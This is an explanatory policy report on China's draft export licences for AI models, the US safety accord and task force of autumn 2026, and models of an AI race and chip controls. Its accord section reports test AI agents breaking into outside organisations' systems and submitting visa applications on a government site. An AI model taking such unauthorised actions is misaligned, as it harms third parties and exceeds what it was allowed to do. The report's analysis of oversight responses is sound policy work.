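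The second test is a size of at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 already meet it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek's models are smaller, though ChinaTalk expects the company's next release to be large enough. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

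Chinese models can pass the size test and fall far short of the computing test because of how engineers design them. Laboratories with too few chips often build a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations for every active parameter and every token, or word fragment:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

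Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token, according to its name. Training it would take 10²⁶ operations after about 175 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active for every token. A rule that counted only operations would therefore miss many of the largest Chinese models. But a company could also avoid the second test by building a model with just under two trillion parameters.

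The third test is the vaguest. It applies to any model that ranks among the world's top ten when a company exports it. The ranking can be for general performance, specialised skills, global use, safety, training efficiency or "others". The ministries did not say whose rankings count, and testing organisations often disagree. A small model could need a licence because it came ninth on a narrow benchmark, then stop needing one a month later when competitors overtook it. Officials would have wide discretion, and companies would find it hard to plan.

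### What "important data" adds

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, broadly defines "important data" as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a more sensitive category.

News reports and lawyers disagree about how the data condition relates to the three tests. According to the Straits Times, a model needs a licence if its developer trained it on important data and it also has either two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead list training on important data as a separate reason for control. The law firms' reading is more likely to be right, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal worked from the annex to the announcement and note that the exceptions for important data do not release a model from the tests of size and rank.

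If the two conditions are separate, a huge model trained only on public websites needs a licence because of its size. A small medical model trained on sensitive hospital records could also need one, although it would pass none of the three tests. This would be true even if the records never left China, because the condition is that the developer used them in training.

There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The other applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of what the developer used and did not significantly improve the ability to develop core technology in its field. For this exception, the developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not repeat the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a developer that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens could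 include up to 30 billion tokens of important data.

### How a company could sell one model abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using no core or important data, and the model does not rank in anyone's top ten. Its size alone puts its core technology on the restricted list, but whether the company needs a licence depends on how foreigners access the model.

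The company first sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers while the model stays on servers in China. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Here it does not, so the company needs no technology export licence. The same goes for access through apps and websites.

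A foreign bank then asks to run the model on its own server abroad, because it does not want to send customers' records to China. Copying the weights to that server is an export, even if the company keeps all the intellectual property, and would need an ordinary licence. If the company ran the model in its own data centre abroad, it would still be exporting the weights, but it could get an automatic licence because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

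| How foreigners use the model | What leaves China | If the ministry adopts the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Answers only | No technology export licence |
| Small version on a phone or computer | A reduced model | No licence, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Full weights | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's server | Full weights | Ordinary licence |
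| Published weights | Full weights, for anyone | Automatic licence for the release; no control afterwards |

In the last row, the ministry proposes to exempt technology already in the public domain and to grant automatic licences for open-source releases. Oddly, our imaginary company would then need full permission to sell its weights to one bank, but could release them as open source with little more than a filing. The bank could then download and run them without asking Beijing. The company would need a licence only for whatever it had kept private, such as its training code.

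Even with an "automatic" licence, a company would have to notify officials before a release, which it does not have to do now, and officials might use that notice to object. The spokesperson promised that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them. Akin cautions that the ministry has not published all the details, so it is not yet clear how often officials would refuse or delay exports.

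China's approach to remote use is the opposite of the one the US Commerce Department took in June, when it treated foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet as an export. The American approach can stop foreigners from using a model's dangerous skills, while the Chinese one lets them pay to use those skills as long as the weights stay in China. The spokesperson described the exemption as applying to restricted models, so it may not cover banned models, such as those trained on core data.

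### Registration and the end of the comment period

The licence requirements were a proposal, and the ministries invited comments until 15 November. But one part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the new catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a technology on the proposed list must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry. This includes exports that were already under way.

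Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner become the owner or actual controller of technology in China. The ministry can add other cases. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

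If our imaginary company had given the bank its weights in late October, under the proposed rules it would have had to register the deal but not wait for a licence. It would also have had to decide for itself whether its technology was on the list. The duty is less clear for published weights. ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases or to code a company shares with its own foreign offices.

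ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system. It thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license. That makes sense, because a ministry used to controlling metals and machines knows little about how often companies send model weights abroad, or to whom. The registration rule also covers deals like the Manus purchase, in which technology in China comes under foreign ownership. Under the final rules, such a deal could need an export licence as well as an investment review. ChinaTalk says this would "codify" the Manus case, but the licence requirement would apply only if the start-up's technology met the thresholds for agents.

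There is little evidence of what happened after 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that the duty to register was in force, but that the list of technologies and the range of activities companies must register were still unsettled. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described the rules as a proposal, but both seem to have been written before the comment period closed. As far as is publicly known, the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by early December. If so, companies still had to register their exports but did not yet need the new licences.

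### Preventing misuse

The Commerce Ministry's main explanation is security. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, the ministry's spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Security explains the proposed ban on such code well. It also helps to explain the proposed bans on models trained on core data and on agents built for government systems, since a foreign intelligence service could study them for secrets and weaknesses.

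Fear of misuse does not explain the treatment of large general models. A foreign criminal could use one through an API without any technology export licence, though the provider could watch for suspicious requests and close the account. Once the weights are published, the provider can do neither, yet the ministry wants to make publication easy. A government that mainly feared a Chinese Mythos in the wrong hands would treat releasing the model's weights as the most dangerous kind of export.

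### Keeping an asset

A wish to keep valuable technology in China would explain more of the list. The licence requirement for ranked models ends once a model is no longer among the best, and the ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. A model loses value when ten others overtake it, but that does not make it safe. The ministry also says companies could still freely export products made with the listed technologies. A solar company could sell panels abroad while keeping its production methods in China, much as an AI company could sell its model's answers while keeping the weights.

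State media make this argument openly. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says the catalogue protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests". The newspaper complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to make Chinese companies leave China. Its example is an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its team and technology to the United States. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speak of keeping core technologies from leaving China.

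Beijing can let companies publish their models' weights while it controls the knowledge needed to build the next ones, because published weights do not reveal the training data or the code that produced them. Publishing the weights gives the current model away, but this openness has brought Chinese laboratories users and trust around the world. Xi also sees protecting such knowledge as a matter of security. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

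### Bargaining with Washington

The ministry says the revision is routine and not directed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called it "more than routine maintenance". He thought Beijing was showing that steadier relations with the West would not stop it from acting. 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, described the draft as retaliation for American limits on chips, but offered no evidence that this was Beijing's reason.

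China has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale. China has also used its export controls on minerals as a bargaining tool. In November 2025 it suspended several of them for the United States for a year, then extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

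AI models give Beijing less leverage than minerals do. American manufacturers struggle to replace Chinese gallium, but American companies have stronger models and can download many Chinese ones for free. The draft may give Beijing more leverage with poorer countries. In it, the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when they need the technology for training, sharing or writing common rules. A government that wants to run a powerful Chinese model on its own servers would then have a reason to join.

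## The White House accord and task force on super intelligence, September to December 2026

While Chinese officials were drafting licences for model exports, American officials faced the more urgent problem of AI agents breaking into outside organisations' systems. This had happened over the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents. By September the heads of both companies wanted the industry to slow down. Members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, had begun inquiries.

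These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the release of Mythos did, because they were sudden and did harm, though the public learned of some of them only months later. They also gave officials a new concern, because the agents had attacked these organisations without anyone intending it, whereas the fear about Mythos was that a criminal might misuse it.

### What Trump said and what he signed

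Trump at first rejected restraints on AI, dismissing the need for guardrails in mid-September and refusing to slow its development later that month. In December the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) still described him as not sharing the fear that people could lose control of AI.

Yet on 29 September he signed an accord on safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX), and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which each company promises four layers of "controls and audits". The dates in the table come from a later White House statement, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

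| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent body assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
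| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Companies listed on American stock exchanges check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But those checks are backed by law. Regulators inspect the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such legal backing. VOA notes that it specifies no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

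Each promise also leaves a lot to the company. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can presumably hire whichever auditor it likes. The internal team works for the same managers who want to release the model. A board committee can overrule managers, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him.

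The FTC offers one indirect route to enforcement. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. If a laboratory falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place, the commission could try the same argument. Nobody has tested this approach, and it would penalize the laboratory for the false claim rather than for the unsafe model.

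The accord also does not address the laboratories' main worry. They had asked for a slower pace, but none of the four promises limits how fast a company trains or releases models, or requires it to withhold a model that fails an audit. A company that slowed down alone would still lose ground to the other five.

The accord may be more useful as a first draft of a law. The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They would then find it awkward to oppose a bill requiring what they had already promised.

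### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced on social media that Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, would lead a Super Intelligence Force. He said its first purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World". The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

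Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vance, Bessent and Hegseth are members. The charter lists David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to the Hindustan Times. With Clayton as chair, neither Bessent nor Cairncross leads on AI, which on paper settles their quarrel in the spring over who should.

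The Force can only make recommendations. Its charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. Members are to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Their report to Trump must also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation.

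The task force has 120 days, but accounts differ on when the period began. If it began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force first met and adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. The later date is more likely to be right. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House, in its summary of that meeting, said the group was formally established for 120 days. That wording also suggests that the Force will close after 120 days unless Trump extends it.

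At the October meeting, members asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last area goes beyond the order of 2 June, which provides for testing models only for cyber skill. Clayton said that Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably this one. Sacks helped stop even a voluntary review of models in May, so he is unlikely to recommend a compulsory one.

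The Force also set up three committees. Michael's handles incident reporting, Kupor's handles critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's handles law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate working group on the accord. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

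### Clayton and the reporting of incidents

In public, Clayton has sounded stricter than Trump. In mid-October he and his vice chairs warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". On 17 October he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said companies cannot blame an autonomous system for what it does. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk (2026).

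Clayton used a case involving Anthropic to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reporting, but he did not say that he supported it. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and stop it from happening again.

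The visa applications also show why such a rule is hard to write. Officials would have to define an incident, and a definition limited to break-ins would probably have missed this one. If the definition included everything an agent did unexpectedly, companies would send thousands of trivial reports. Officials would also have to decide how quickly companies must report and what happens to those that don't. House Democrats had already asked five frontier laboratories to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, but the laboratories could legally ignore the request.

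A lasting requirement would need an act of Congress. Trump might be able to impose a temporary one himself, since Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act. But Trump would then have to bring back something close to the order he revoked.

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's memorandum mentions foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or otherwise break the law. The task force is therefore concerned more with people who misuse AI than with laboratories that lose control of it.

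On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's efforts to prevent wrongdoing with AI. It emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what a system may do on its own, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Prosecutors consider such efforts when they decide whether to charge a company, so a laboratory that had kept its promises under the accord might be treated more leniently. This gives companies a weak reason to keep those promises, because it matters only if prosecutors think somebody has broken an existing law.

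### The December meeting with the companies

Members of the Force met representatives of the six companies on the same day. They agreed on dates that outsiders can use to check whether each company has hired an auditor or formed a team, though checking whether the auditor does good work will be harder. The White House did not say what the "minimum internal standards" due by 31 January must contain.

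The last of these dates falls shortly before the Force's deadline, so Clayton should be able to tell Trump whether the companies kept their word. If the Force then closes, it is unclear who will check on the companies.

The meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that affect encryption. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Even so, according to Zvi's AI newsletter *AI #197*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. This is some evidence for Clayton's belief in dialogue, since the companies and the government gave the same advice and no law required it. But the companies had nothing to lose by giving it, and cooperation will be much harder when officials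 want a company to delay a profitable model.

### Objections and the administration's reply

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public-relations exercise. David Robinson, who used to help lead safety work at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that self-regulation "is no substitute for hard law".

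Clayton replies that rules for AI should develop through dialogue, citing how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison only weakly supports him, because banks are candid with the Federal Reserve partly because its examiners can demand their records and order them to change. A laboratory can stop talking to the Force whenever it likes. The administration could argue more convincingly that nobody yet knows which controls work, and that a few months of audits would help Congress write a sensible law. Whether that is its plan will depend on what the Force recommends.

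Judged by the four signs of a serious response, the administration gave super intelligence a great deal of attention that autumn. The vice president, two cabinet secretaries and the intelligence chief sat on one body, which reported to the president. The administration also proposed a channel to China for warnings about AI incidents. It announced no significant new money for the Force or for testing models.

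The accord gave the government little new control over models, since officials can't even make a company hire an auditor under it. They still have the export powers that Lutnick used in June, and the threat that officials will use them again may do more to make companies keep their promises than anything in the accord.

### What the midterms changed

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests, whatever voters told NBC's pollsters about it. But he thinks the Democratic victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely.

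Oversight will change fastest. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas, which legally require companies to hand over documents and send witnesses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that they will begin with safety incidents and model testing. They are also likely to ask how staff changes have affected the government's testing centre, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). But subpoenas can't make a witness helpful. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to Congress around the start of December, he reportedly mostly said that he did not know or could not remember.

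New laws will be much harder to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm in a way that would be illegal for a person. Democrats are divided on whether to go further, for example by requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter as banks do.

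Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump reminded Congress of his veto the day after the election. Overriding it would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. An analyst quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) therefore expects two years of confrontation and gridlock. Hashim is right that the chances have improved, but they were low before. Democrats may do best to attach AI rules to the annual defence or spending bills, which Trump would find harder to veto.

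The election has a more certain effect on state laws. Companies had hoped Congress would override them with a single, lighter federal standard. Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so the laws of California, New York and other states will probably remain the strictest that American developers face at home.

Mandatory incident reporting is the new federal idea most likely to pass. Cantwell wants it, and the Force is studying it. Dario Amodei published an essay around the beginning of December on what AI legislation should contain. If Clayton recommends mandatory reporting in February, Republicans could vote for it as their own administration's proposal.

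## How each state's response affects the other: race models and the chip controls

The White House accord and Beijing's draft licences set rules for each country's own companies. But each government also has to guess what the other's measures are for, and if it guesses wrong, it may respond to a threat that nobody intended. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a state takes steps to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and does the same, and both can end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones.

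Advanced AI comes close to that worst case. Both defenders and attackers can use Mythos, so a step Anthropic took to protect software looked to analysts in China like a threat to Chinese banks and hospitals. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to recommend videos or to train a model for the army.

Several researchers have built mathematical models of such rivalries. The models leave out most of politics, but they show which beliefs make a rivalry more dangerous. The American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, are a case to compare with the models.

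### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

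A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*. To find it, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When it wins in a rival's place, it gains *se* on average, because the AI works with probability *s* and a working AI is worth *e* more to the team if the team owns it. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals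 the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1.

The expected payoffs illustrate the first result. A team that keeps its safety at 0.5 wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If it cuts its safety to 0.3, it wins 68 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.20. If it raises its safety to 0.7, it wins only 32 per cent of the time and expects 0.22. If both teams took full precautions, each would expect 0.5, but either could then get 0.54 by cutting its own safety to 0.75, and this incentive drives safety down.

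More teams make the race more dangerous. Safety falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five. A low μ is also dangerous, because skill then counts for little and a team can gain a lot by taking risks. Governments can do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they have more influence over enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

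### What rivals learn by spying

If every team knows every other team's capability, safety depends on the gap Δ (delta) between the best team and the second best. The second team can win only if it sets its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, which would give it a payoff of less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. The further ahead the leader is, the more careful it can be.

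For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge chooses its precautions for an average race, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to take more risks.

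In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers knew so little about how hard AI was that the first row was fairly realistic. Laboratories can now test their own models in detail, which puts them closer to the second row, and spying on each other moves them towards the third. In this table, spying does not change the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. But with μ = 2 and full enmity, the risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent when each team learns the other's capability.

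Intelligence agencies should therefore expect a report that the rival is far behind to give their government room for caution. A report that the rival is close behind leaves less room, even if it is mistaken.

Secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep, an effect that a model of a single race leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can agree to slow down together and watch whether the others comply. They see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, because laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Information about rivals' capabilities may therefore make a truce easier to keep, even though it makes a race more dangerous.

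People behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option. They also took account of what their opponent had done in earlier rounds. This is weak evidence about governments, because players in a game aren't responsible for a country, but it suggests that keeping a rival behind may make the rival less careful.

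### Two ways to describe the choice to race

Governments choose whether to race as well as how careful to be. Game theorists usually describe that choice as either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. The difference is in what a state would get by racing alone:

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
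| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which stresses that only their order matters. In that column, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side would gain by breaking it.

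In a trust dilemma, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence has this form because the race would be very dangerous even for the winner. Neither side would gain by breaking an agreement, but either might race if it expected the other to.

The payoffs determine how much trust a state needs in order to hold back. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, a state that holds back gets 4*p* on average, while one that races gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. A government that puts its rival's chance of restraint at 60 per cent should therefore race, even if both governments would prefer not to.

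Fear of the race itself lowers the threshold. If racing together is worth 1 instead of 2, *p* only has to be above 1/2. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Which column is right depends mainly on what the winner would get. Someone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest, as Aschenbrenner does, will choose the prisoner's dilemma column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be so decisive, because a rival could steal the model's weights, copy its abilities by distillation or attack the data centre, and a country that rushed might lose control of its own system. They admit that these arguments are not conclusive, since AI might also improve security enough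 to stop theft and sabotage.

The two governments may disagree about which situation they are in. Suppose Beijing sees a trust dilemma but is sure that Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing then expects the Americans to race whatever China does, so *p* is zero and Beijing should race too. This prevents cooperation even if Beijing is wrong about Washington.

These models also have only two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most had no chance of training a frontier model, so two players is a fair simplification for now, but it will become less fair if training gets much cheaper.

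### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a way to prevent a race that doesn't require states to trust each other. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it finished.

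Rivals would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting a model's training so that the model performed badly for no obvious reason. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that to missile strikes. In the worst case, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it was finished.

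The authors think this is already the default situation and that states only have to recognise it. They still recommend that governments make it more stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and was capable enough of sabotaging it. Espionage might reveal a huge training run, but a small team that has found a much better algorithm is harder to notice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually make it possible to train dangerous models without huge data centres, so sabotage could at best delay them.

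Deterrence also requires leaders to already believe in the danger, because a government that doesn't expect a rival's project to succeed has little reason to threaten it. In 2025 most of China's influential policy advisers reportedly did not think AGI was close.

The more serious worry is that cyber defence could improve, since models like Mythos can find and fix the flaws that saboteurs rely on. If cyberattacks stopped working, saboteurs would have only missiles left, and a mistaken report about one data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't say which risk is greater.

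History offers limited support for the idea that the threat of sabotage deters states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three examples of states sabotaging dangerous programmes: the Allies' attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. These show that states do resort to sabotage, but in none of the three did the threat of it persuade the other side to stop. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

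### The chip controls, from 2022 to the H200

The United States has tried a milder way of holding a rival back. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. The department said it was concerned about their use by China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. But weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold back their whole economy.

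Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and a year later Commerce restricted those too. In December 2025 Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that Commerce set in January 2026. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to pass checks, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller supplied to American customers. The United States also charged a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips as they passed through the country.

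Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. This argument concerns security as well as profit, because a country that depends on American chips has less reason to build its own.

Beijing did not want to depend on Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese authorities had approved some imports by March, according to press reports cited in PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). But by early November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

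On 17 November, the week after Huang stepped down, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related models there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the interim chief executive did not explain the decision. Beijing's refusal of the chips and growing political pressure in Washington are both likely reasons. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University pointed out that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

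### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. After the first US chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.

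Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A frontier laboratory uses many thousands, so the rule would cover large training runs but not a small company's experiments. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

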